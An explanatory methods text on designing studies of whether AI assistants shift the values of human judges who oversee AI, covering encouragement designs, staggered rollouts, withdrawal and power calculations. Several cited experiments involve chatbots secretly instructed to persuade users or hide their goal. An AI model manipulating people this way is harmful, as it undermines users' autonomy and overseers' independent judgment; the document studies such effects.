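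*Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) examines how large a direct effect would have to be before the estimated effect loses significance or changes sign. For the invented pool, the sign changes once g exceeds 0.06 SD. The estimate loses significance at a much smaller direct effect, about 0.006 SD, because the difference of 0.06 SD between the groups is barely twice its chance error. Few researchers could honestly claim that a year of payments and reminders had a direct effect smaller than 0.006 SD.

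Researchers should base the range for g on evidence, such as results from a placebo group or from a test on judges whose use can't change. They should write the range down before they see the study's results, because otherwise they could pick one just narrow enough to keep their conclusion.

For yes-or-no verdicts, such as approving or rejecting an answer, it may be easier to describe the encouragement's direct effect as the share of people whose verdict it could change. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives the tightest possible limits on the complier effect given that share. Researchers would then have to defend a claim such as "at most 2% of judges would approve this answer just because of the reminders".

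In some studies the exclusion restriction is almost certainly false. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, analyzed a trial that sent text messages to people with diabetes and asked them to reply to some of the messages. The researchers wanted to know how the benefit depended on replying, but reading a message can remind someone to take a pill even if they never reply. The researchers therefore assumed that the program's effect on people who never reply is a fraction, between 0 and 1, of its effect on people who always do. The effect on people who always reply then lies between the intention-to-treat effect and the usual ratio.

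If the 0.06 SD and 0.30 came from a study like this, in which only encouraged judges could use the tool, the limits would be 0.06 and 0.20 SD. The lower limit describes a case where the encouragement affects everyone equally, whether or not they use AI, and AI use itself has no effect. So 0.06 SD is not the smallest effect that AI could have had.

Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2018), in *Bounds on Average Treatment Effects with an Invalid Instrument*, avoid choosing a size for the direct effect by making assumptions about which groups have higher average outcomes. They applied this method to a lottery that gave low-income adults in Oregon a chance to apply for public health insurance, where about 30% of people were compliers. The resulting limits on the effect were considerably wider than with the exclusion restriction. For several outcomes, the standard estimate fell outside these limits,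 so either the exclusion restriction or their own assumption was wrong. If the exclusion restriction was wrong, the standard estimates were too high, though not by enough to overturn the original study's main findings.

### What judges know about the study

Drug trials often keep patients from knowing whether they received the drug or a placebo. Hirano and colleagues note that this blinding is typically impossible in encouragement designs, and researchers can't urge a judge to use AI without her noticing. But they can avoid telling her that they expect AI to change her verdicts. One team could run the encouragement while another runs the case panel, so the two look unrelated. Judges can still notice that their employer promotes AI, and over a year some will probably work out the connection or hear about it from colleagues.

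Judges also have to consent to the study, and explaining what it is about may change how AI affects them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their minds, and gave their views again. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively.

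The warning reduced the change in views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When the researchers instead pooled raw points on a 100-point scale, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points without a warning. The two estimates differ because the shifts varied a lot between topics and the two methods weight the topics differently. Both reductions were statistically significant. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI either, so a survey about trust might not show that a consent form had made judges more resistant to persuasion.

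The wording seems to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among those given no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who also read the chatbot's instructions, including its instruction to hide its goal. The label probably had no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Mentioning AI in a consent form is therefore probably harmless, but explaining that it might influence judges' values may not be.

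Warnings don't always work this well. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain titles. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when there was a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The difference was not significant. People may care less about being steered toward a book than toward a political opinion, and it's hard to say which a judge's verdict resembles more. All these experiments used chatbots instructed to persuade and measured the effect within a single session. A warning might matter less with an ordinary assistant, or wear off over a year.

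If a warning does halve AI's influence, it matters a great deal who receives it. Suppose AI makes unwarned users 0.20 SD more permissive and warned users 0.10 SD. The training hour for encouraged judges includes the warning, and nobody else gets it. Encouragement then makes compliers 0.10 SD more permissive, because they now use AI. But it makes always-users 0.10 SD less permissive than they would have been, because they now resist it. With 30% compliers and 50% always-users, the intention-to-treat effect is

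0.30 × 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.10 = −0.02 SD

and dividing by 0.30 gives −0.067 SD. The researchers would conclude that AI makes judges slightly stricter, even though it made every user more permissive.

Giving all judges the same information before the random draw prevents this error. But if that information includes the warning, the study estimates the effect on warned judges, 0.10 SD, which is half the effect on judges who use AI at work without the warning. The consent form could instead describe a study of how verdicts change over time, and researchers could explain the study fully when it ends, if an ethics board agrees that this gives judges enough information. If the board allows both versions, researchers could give each to a random half of the judges and measure how much the wording changes the effect.

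## Starting AI exposure at different dates

If every judge starts using AI on the same day, researchers cannot tell how its effect builds up over time, even with assigned doses or nudges, because the time since a judge started (exposure time) rises in step with the date (calendar time). Abraham and Sun (2018) point out in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that this happens within any single cohort (a group that starts together). With several cohorts, researchers can separate the two by comparing judges who have started with judges who have not.

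Medical researchers call the randomized version of this design a stepped-wedge trial. All groups, often hospitals or wards, begin without the treatment, and each switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, say the design suits treatments that would be unethical to withhold permanently or impossible to introduce everywhere at once. It also suits a study of overseers, because many of METR's developers refused to give up AI, and a few months' wait is probably easier to accept than a year without it.

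### A rollout in three steps

Suppose researchers randomly divide the invented pool of 5,200 judges into three groups of about 1,733, which start using AI at months 0, 4 and 8. Background change makes everyone 0.01 SD more permissive each month, and AI use adds another 0.02 SD per month. (These rates keep the arithmetic simple and won't add up to the pool's 0.20 SD.) All judges rate the fixed case panel every four months, and each group starts just after a panel session. The table shows how many SD each group's average verdict has moved since month 0.

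| Group | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (starts at month 0) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second (starts at month 4) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Third (starts at month 8) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Between months 4 and 8, the second group moves by 0.12 SD, while the third group, which hasn't started using AI yet, moves by 0.04 SD. The difference, 0.08 SD, is the true effect of the second group's first four months with AI.

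The first group also moves by 0.12 SD over the same months, because its judges go through the same background change and another four months of AI use. Comparing the second group with the first therefore gives a difference of zero. Anyone who relied on this comparison would conclude that AI has no effect, even though it is moving both groups at the same speed.

The comparison would be fine if AI had its full effect at once and the effect then stayed constant, because any later change in the first group would come only from background trends. That may be realistic for a surgical checklist, but it seems much less likely for a change in someone's values.

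### Why the standard regression gets this wrong

Few researchers would choose the second comparison on purpose, but a very common method makes it for them. A two-way fixed-effects regression fits the equation

verdict = group level + month level + b × AI + error

where AI is 0 before a group starts and 1 afterward. The group level absorbs lasting differences between groups, the month level absorbs background change, and b is supposed to be the effect of AI. According to de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019 used regressions of this kind.

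The trouble comes from having a single b. The equation assumes that once a group has started, AI keeps its verdicts a fixed distance from where they would have been. If the group keeps moving, the regression attributes the extra movement to background change and subtracts it from the groups that start later. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that with two groups and three sessions, b is the plain average of two comparisons. For the first two groups in the example, using months 0, 4 and 8, that gives

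b = (0.08 + 0) / 2 = 0.04 SD

The 0.08 comes from comparing the first group with the second while the second was still waiting to start. The 0 comes from comparing the second group with the first after both had started, which the survey calls a "forbidden comparison".

Using all three groups and all four sessions doesn't help, because b is still 0.04 SD. It is a weighted sum of the true effects, and the survey's formula gives these weights:

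| Months of use | True effect | Weight in b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 SD | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.16 SD | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.24 SD | −0.3 |

The weights add up to 1, but the effect of the longest exposure has a negative weight. The estimate is therefore half the smallest true effect. It can also have the wrong sign. If AI had little effect for eight months and then a large one, so that the three effects were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20 SD, b would be −0.032 SD. This would imply that AI makes judges slightly stricter, although it made every group more permissive.

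Kenny and colleagues found the same fault in stepped-wedge trials, where the usual models also assume an immediate and constant effect. Their formula gives the weights in the table if the model places no restrictions on the groups' starting levels. They reanalyzed a trial in which twelve Australian hospital wards lost their weekend health services at staggered dates. Assuming a constant effect, they estimated that the removal increased the logarithm of patients' length of stay by 0.11, which means stays about 12% longer. When they allowed a separate effect for each period since the removal, the average was 0.23, or about 26% longer. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) extends the warning to trials of more than one treatment, so a study that staggers the introduction of two assistants would have the same problem.

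### Comparing only with judges who have not started

The repair is to stop using groups that have already started as a comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group at each date:

effect on a group at month t = the group's change since its last session before starting − the change over the same months among judges who have not started by month t

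In the example, this produces three estimates:

- first group at month 4: 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 SD
- first group at month 8: 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 SD
- second group at month 8: 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 SD

All three are correct. Researchers can then average them by months of use, which gives 0.08 SD after four months and 0.16 SD after eight. They can also average them by date to see whether AI had more effect at some times of year than at others.

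The method assumes that all the groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call parallel trends. Assigning start dates at random makes this true apart from chance differences, but otherwise it may fail. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used this method to compare open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times with projects that had not adopted it yet. The projects' developers chose when to adopt Cursor, and some may have done so because they expected a busy few months.

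Abraham and Sun reach a similar result with a regression that has a separate term for each cohort at each length of exposure. They then average the cohorts' estimates for each length, weighting by cohort size. Adding terms for months of use to the standard regression, without separating the cohorts, is simpler and works if AI affects every cohort in the same way. Otherwise, the estimate for month four can include effects from other months.

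Survey data on older Americans who were hospitalized illustrate the danger. The standard regression suggested that a hospital stay lowers out-of-pocket medical spending and raises earnings. The proposed method estimated that a stay raises spending and lowers earnings, which is much more plausible.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 regressions with staggered starts from 116 economics papers. Switching to an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's changed the sign of the result in 14.9% of comparisons, but the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 3.9%. Standard errors were 40% larger on average. Switching to an estimator that predicts each group's path without treatment, using data on those who had not started it, changed the sign in 12.0% of comparisons, but the sign changed and the estimates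 differed significantly in only 2.8%. Standard errors were 9% larger on average.

So correcting the fault would probably overturn fewer published findings than the theory might suggest. This is only modestly reassuring for a study of value drift because, as Hull explains, the bias is small when effects vary little or in no particular pattern, and worst when an effect grows with every month of use.

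Random start dates don't remove the problem either. Hull notes that when treatment is as good as random, the standard regression has an equivalent form whose weights are never negative, but Kenny and colleagues found negative weights in randomized trials. The example suggests how both can be right. If AI's effect depended only on the date, the weights on months 4, 8 and 12 would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Negative weights appear only when the effect depends on how long a judge has used AI, which is what the study is meant to find out.

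Randomizing the start dates allows more precise estimates. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) derives an estimator for randomly timed starts that, in simulations, gives substantially narrower confidence intervals than Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. The paper also describes permutation tests, in which researchers reshuffle the start dates among the judges thousands of times, recalculate the effect each time, and count how often it is as large as the effect they originally found.

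### After the last group has started

By month 12 in the example, every judge uses AI, so the first group has no clean comparison. It has moved by 0.36 SD, but we can't tell how much of that is background change.

The simplest solution is to split the 5,200 judges into four groups of 1,300 and have the fourth wait until the study year is over before starting. At month 12, the fourth group's verdicts would have moved by 0.12 SD, which is the background change. Subtracting this from the first group's 0.36 SD gives 0.24 SD, the effect of a full year of use. The drawback is that a quarter of the judges have to wait a year, and some will use a chatbot at home in the meantime.

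Without such a group, researchers can still estimate the effect of twelve months of use if they assume that the third group's first four months with AI had the same effect as everyone else's. At month 12 the first group is 0.16 SD ahead of the third, which is the difference between the effects of twelve months of use and of four. Adding the 0.08 SD that they found earlier for four months gives 0.24 SD again. Kenny and colleagues recommend considering extra measurements after every group has started. In their simulations, these made estimates of the long-term effect considerably more precise, but using them requires the same assumption.

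Kenny and colleagues assume that effects don't depend on the date and warn that a major outside shock could make this false. A new model could easily do so. Suppose the developer releases a more persuasive version at month 8, which moves judges by 0.04 SD a month instead of 0.02. The third group's first four months would then have an effect of 0.16 SD, and an analysis that sorted judges only by months of use would average the effects of the old and new models. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) deals with effects that depend on either exposure time or calendar time.

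With a never-started group, researchers could at least see that the first four months of use had an effect of 0.08 SD in the first two groups and 0.16 SD in the third. Because judges were assigned to groups at random, the difference must come from something about the dates, perhaps the new model or a news story in the same month that made judges trust chatbots more. Keeping a random half of the judges on the old model would show whether the new model was responsible, in effect adding dose arms to the rollout.

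### When judges know what is coming

The methods above also assume that AI doesn't change a group's verdicts before the group starts using it. Judges who know they will get an AI assistant in May might try a chatbot in April, or begin to view the chatbots in the panel more favorably.

Suppose this makes the second group 0.03 SD more permissive just before month 4, but its verdicts still reach 0.16 SD at month 8. Its change between the two sessions is then 0.09 SD instead of 0.12. Subtracting the third group's 0.04 leaves 0.05 SD, which understates the effect by more than a third. Measuring the change from month 0 instead gives 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 SD, provided the third group isn't anticipating anything yet.

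Abraham and Sun consider the assumption plausible if people don't know when their treatment will begin. Researchers could therefore tell all the judges at the start that they will get AI at some point, but give each group its date only a few days ahead. They can also check for anticipation by comparing the second and third groups, which should change by the same amount between months 0 and 4 if there is none. They shouldn't use the standard regression for this check. Abraham and Sun show that its estimates for the months before a start can include effects from the months after it, creating an apparent difference where none exists.

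### Taking AI away again

In a rollout, judges give their verdicts while they are still using AI. Even if they rate the panel without its help, a shift in their verdicts may last only as long as they keep using it. A judge who works with a lenient assistant every day might return to her old standard a month after she stops, which is a different problem for a developer than a lasting change of mind.

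In a randomized withdrawal, researchers have a random subset of current users stop. In the example, a random half of the first group could stop at month 8, when AI has made them 0.16 SD more permissive. By month 12, the never-started group has moved by 0.12 SD. The judges who stopped will then be at 0.28 SD if the effect of AI persists in full, or at 0.12 SD if it fades completely. The judges who continued will be at 0.36 SD in either case.

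Comparing only those who stopped with those who continued would be harder to interpret, because a gap between them could mean either that the effect faded among those who stopped or that it persisted while continued use added to it in the others.

Withdrawal may also be harder to carry out than a delayed start, because judges will have come to rely on the tool. Those most attached to it are the most likely to keep using it in secret or to leave the study. Even then, researchers can avoid selection bias by comparing the two halves as originally assigned, as long as everyone keeps rating the panel.

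Crossover trials, in which people switch between treatments in a random order, are an alternative to staggered starts when effects disappear quickly. But a judge who used AI in the first half of a study may bring changed values into the second half, and her AI-free months would then not show how she would have judged without AI.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), one of the best-known studies of AI in the workplace, included an unplanned withdrawal of AI access. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during chats, which agents could edit or ignore. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents.

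When the assistant unexpectedly went down, agents still did better than they had before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting learning, which seems reasonable, since nobody chose when the outages happened. But an outage is a weak test of whether an effect fades over months.

The study relied on the company's rollout schedule, which was not randomized. If managers gave the assistant first to teams that were already about to improve, some of the gain would have happened without it. The Alibaba trial by Ni and colleagues randomized access but had only one start date.

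Agents followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, so an agent's exposure was greater in her eighth month than in her first. In any staggered study, an effect that grows with months of use may therefore partly reflect heavier use, and researchers need logs to separate the two. Even the most skilled agents came to follow the suggestions more, although this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Their idea of a good reply may have changed, or accepting a suggestion may just have been easier. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured output, not values.

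### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that using AI changes people's unaided judgment comes from medicine. It concerns skill rather than values, because there is a correct answer to whether a growth in the colon is an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting such growths. After its introduction, the system was on some days and off on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

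The centers all started between November 25 and December 14, 2021, which was in practice a single start. Soon afterward, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the medical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that this workload, not AI, may have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worries that the two periods had different kinds of patients, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent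 looking, which could greatly affect detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. They also note that the second period had more male patients, which should have raised detection. But adjusting for patient characteristics cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of a change in workload that affected all four centers at nearly the same time. In a later reply to letters in the journal, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials that pay careful attention to control conditions and time effects.

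If doctors had started using AI at random dates spread over a year, some would have been using it for months by January while others were still waiting. Both groups would have faced the longer lists, the new mix of patients and the winter. If unaided detection had fallen equally in both groups, AI would not have been the cause. If it had fallen only among doctors who had started, and in each new group after that group's start date, workload and season would have been poor explanations.

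Randomizing the start dates of the four centers would not have been enough, however, because four centers can start in only 24 different orders. Even the most extreme result would have had a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck. Randomly assigning a start date to each of the 19 doctors would have been better, if the centers could switch the system on for some doctors and off for others.

Random start dates would also not have shown why a drop happened. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They don't consider this harmful in itself, as long as doctors keep enough skill to work when the tool is missing or wrong.

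The Polish centers randomized whether AI was on or off on a given day. In the months after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. AI looks helpful on that comparison, but both rates are below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Similarly, a study of overseers that switched AI on and off by the day would measure how AI changes the verdicts a judge gives with its help, but would miss any drift that persists on days without it.

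A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish study's adjusted ratio was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway.

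Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided work after AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the decline may be real but temporary. But the Norwegian doctors all went through the three phases in the same order, and the last phase came on average about a year after the experienced doctors' first examinations in the study, so another year of practice could have hidden a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the lack of decline there a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that practice over so long a period could have hidden a loss there too. If a random half of the Norwegian doctors had kept AI while the rest lost it, and both halves had done some examinations without it, both would have had the same extra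 year of practice.

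## Choosing a design and deciding how many judges it needs

The choice of design depends mostly on how far researchers can control judges' AI use. If judges work in an office on the employer's computers, researchers can give AI to some and withhold it from others, or assign several doses if they want to know how much AI it takes to change verdicts. If judges work at home on their own laptops, an assigned dose is hard to enforce, so randomly encouraging some of them to use AI is usually better.

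A staggered start may not be the best design, even if every judge must eventually use AI. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that medical researchers choose it too readily. In a staggered start, the verdicts without AI come from earlier months, on average, than the verdicts with AI. The analysis therefore has to remove the background trend with a statistical model, and a wrong model biases the result. A simpler trial also gives every judge AI, but half start now and the other half start when the study ends. It compares the two halves in the same month, so it needs no model of the trend.

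Hemming and Taljaard accept a staggered start when managers refuse the longer wait, or when limited capacity forces a gradual rollout. Their warning applies mainly to trials that randomize a few hospitals or clinics. With thousands of individually assigned judges, the groups are unlikely to have very different trends. Staggered starts also help researchers studying value drift separate the effects of months of use from those of the calendar date.

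| Design | What it identifies | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded exposure | Effect of more AI use compared with less, or of one kind compared with another | Judges keep roughly to their assigned dose | Judges use AI at home, so the arms barely differ |
| Randomized encouragement | Effect of AI use on compliers | Encouragement changes verdicts only through AI use and puts nobody off | AI use rises too little, or the encouragement itself changes verdicts |
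| Staggered start | Effect after each length of use | Judges don't react before their start date | Analysts use groups that have already started as the comparison |

### From an effect to a number of judges

Suppose researchers compare two groups of n judges, and V is the variance of the outcome (the square of its standard deviation). The difference between the groups has a chance error of √(2V/n). By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its chance error. But estimates scatter around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect has to be 0.84 errors larger, or 2.80 errors in all:

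intention-to-treat effect = 2.80 × √(2V / n)

Solving for n gives

judges per group = 2 × 2.80² × V / effect² = 15.68 × V / effect²

In the invented pool, the outcome is each judge's change in score between the first and last panel sessions. If scores have a variance of 1 in each session and correlate at 0.7 between the two, the change has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. If all judges did as they were told, detecting an effect of 0.20 SD would require 15.68 × 0.6 / 0.20², or about 235 judges per group.

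With encouragement and a first stage of 0.30, the groups differ by only 0.06 SD. The study then needs 15.68 × 0.6 / 0.06², or about 2,610 judges per group, which is why the invented pool has 5,200 judges. In general, the number needed grows with one over the square of the first stage:

judges needed = judges needed under full compliance / first stage²

Halving either the first stage or the effect therefore quadruples the number of judges needed. If AI moved compliers by only 0.10 SD, each group would need about 10,450 judges.

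Improving measurement often costs less than recruiting more judges. The table shows how many judges each group needs to detect a complier effect of 0.20 SD.

| Outcome | Correlation between sessions | Variance | Full compliance | First stage of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | – | 1 | 392 | 4,360 |
| Change score | 0.7 | 0.60 | 235 | 2,610 |
| Final verdict, adjusted for the first | 0.7 | 0.51 | 200 | 2,220 |
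| Change score | 0.9 | 0.20 | 78 | 870 |
| Final verdict, adjusted for the first | 0.9 | 0.19 | 74 | 830 |

(The chance error of 0.028 SD given earlier for two groups of 2,600 is for final verdicts alone. With change scores, it falls to 0.021 SD.)

A change score subtracts the whole of the first verdict, including its noise. Adjusting for the first verdict in a regression subtracts only as much of it as helps predict the last verdict, which reduces the variance to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 at a correlation of 0.7. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (2012) finds large gains from this adjustment when repeated measurements correlate weakly. In the table, the adjusted analysis needs 15% fewer judges than a change score at a correlation of 0.7, but only 5% fewer at 0.9.

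The same paper shows that taking several follow-ups can give more power than dividing the same number of measurements between a baseline and a single follow-up. If judges rated the panel three times in the last month, and every pair of sessions correlated at 0.7, the average of the three sessions, adjusted for the first verdict, would have a variance of 0.31, and about 1,350 judges per group would be enough.

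The correlation in these formulas must be the one over the whole study. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.586 for a single idea after about three weeks. A panel of many cases should have a higher correlation, but judges have more time to change in different ways over a year, so a short pilot will probably overestimate the correlation.

### The cost of assigning whole teams

Judges on the same team talk to each other, so researchers may prefer to encourage whole teams. But if teammates' verdicts tend to change together, each additional teammate provides less new information. The number of judges needed has to be multiplied by

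1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation

With 20 judges per team and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group would then need about 5,100 judges instead of 2,610, which is nearly twice the pool.

Smaller correlations increase the required sample much less. *Structured implementation of digital, systematically updated guideline recommendations for enhanced adherence*, the plan for a trial of a treatment-guideline app, assumed 17 people per group and a correlation of 0.01, which raised its required sample only from 204 to 237. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a year of old panel data before deciding.

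Whether this protection justifies assigning whole teams depends on how much judges influence one another. In their hospital trial, Chen and colleagues found no change in how doctors treated other patients when some patients had access to a chatbot, and no change in the doctors' practice after the trial ended. But judges who discuss difficult cases every day probably affect each other more than a patient affects a doctor. If researchers assign teams, they also need an interval for the complier effect that accounts for the grouping. Edwards, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials*, evaluate a resampling method for yes-or-no outcomes.

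### How much AI use to plan for

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programs, says researchers often underestimate how strongly the first stage affects power. The economist David McKenzie gives an extreme case in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. Only 0.8% of the people offered a financial education program took part. By the inverse-square rule, a study with that take-up needs more than 15,000 times the sample of one with full take-up.

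McKenzie also shows when the rule is too pessimistic. In an example based on that experiment, power falls from 99.7% with full take-up to 64.7% when half take part, but only to 90.4% if that half is exactly the people whom the program affects most. Power could also fall less than the rule predicts if the most impressionable judges responded most to encouragement, but the opposite is possible too, so the rule is safer for planning.

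A large workplace trial gives a more realistic first stage. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, some of whom got an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. Nearly 40% of those with access used it regularly during the six-month study. A first stage of 0.40 would require about 1,470 judges per group, using change scores that correlate at 0.7. But most workers in the trial could also use tools such as ChatGPT, so their total AI use may have risen by less. A 17-point rise, as in Chen and colleagues' hospital trial, would require about 8,140 judges per group.

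Even careful planners can greatly overestimate how often a treatment will reach participants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For a random group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. In a test on 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, the chatbot raised the subject in 30% of cases when told to argue for the policy and 23% when told to argue against it. In the experiment itself, it did so in about 3.4% of conversations.

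Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the chatbot, and the share reached 60%. They made these changes for all participants to keep the comparison between the groups fair. In the end, assignment raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. A study planned for full exposure that gets a 51-point difference instead needs about 3.8 times as many people to keep the same power.

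Researchers could also recruit only likely compliers. Carter, Delavande and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Screening in Experiments with Partial Compliance*, propose asking people before random assignment whether they would take the treatment if offered it and whether they would take it if not. Researchers could then exclude always-users and never-users, who add only noise to an estimate of the complier effect. If the answers were perfectly accurate, researchers could screen about 1,570 judges from a pool like the invented one, keep the 470 compliers, and get the same power as with 5,200 unscreened judges.

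However, people may predict their own behavior badly, and excluding real compliers changes whose effect the study estimates. Carter and colleagues therefore recommend asking the questions but keeping everyone in the experiment. Suppose 40% of judges say they would comply, and encouragement raises AI use among them by 60 points. Compliers in this group then make up 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the whole pool. Since 30% of the pool are compliers, an estimate based on this group alone would leave out a fifth of them. The questions might also make judges more aware that the study is about AI use, so it would be wise to mix them with other questions.

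If one company has too few judges, several could run the same study and combine their results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials of an AI coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, because each trial was noisy on its own. Across all 4,867 software developers, the assistant increased output by 26%, but the standard error was still 10 percentage points. To study overseers this way, the companies would first need to agree on a common case panel.

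### Combining start dates with two strengths of encouragement

A larger study can answer several questions at once by randomizing both the strength of encouragement and its start date. In the invented pool, it could look like this:

| Start of encouragement | Weekly reminders | Reminders and $20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 600 judges | 600 judges |
| Month 4 | 600 judges | 600 judges |
| Month 8 | 600 judges | 600 judges |
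| Never | 1,600 judges in a single group | |

Comparing each row with the never-encouraged group at month 12 shows the effect of 12, 8 and 4 months of encouragement. Researchers can also compare the first four months of encouragement in all three rows to check whether the effect depends on when encouragement started.

Using two strengths of encouragement helps separate the effect of AI use from any direct effect of the encouragement on verdicts. Suppose reminders alone raise AI use by 15 percentage points and make verdicts 0.04 SD more permissive, while reminders with payment raise use by 30 points and make verdicts 0.06 SD more permissive. Dividing each change in verdicts by the matching change in AI use gives complier effects of 0.27 and 0.20 SD. Comparing the two encouraged groups with each other gives only 0.13 SD, because their verdicts differ by 0.02 SD and their AI use by 15 points.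 All these results would fit if the reminders themselves made judges 0.02 SD more permissive, since both groups get reminders and comparing them removes that effect. The results would also fit if the two encouragements reached different compliers. The comparison would not remove any direct effect of the payment.

Using more groups makes each comparison less precise. When one group of 600 is compared with the 1,600 never-encouraged judges, the chance error of a change score is about 0.037 SD. Detecting a complier effect of 0.20 SD with 80% power would then require the encouragement to raise AI use by about 52 percentage points. If it raises use by only 30 points (a first stage of 0.30), the developer would need a much larger pool or should settle for two groups.

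*Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs* (2024) shows that the standard regression can mislead even when the start dates of encouragement are random, unless the encouragement's effects on both AI use and outcomes stay stable. It is safer to compare each group's AI use and verdicts with those of the never-encouraged judges, then divide the difference in verdicts by the difference in use.

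Judges can also start and stop using AI as they please. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) allows for this, but assumes that outcomes depend on a person's current treatment and not on earlier treatment. That assumption is hard to accept for value drift, which may persist after a judge stops using AI. Defining the dose as total hours of AI use since the study began avoids treating a judge who has stopped as if she had never used AI, but it assumes that early hours affect her values as much as recent ones.

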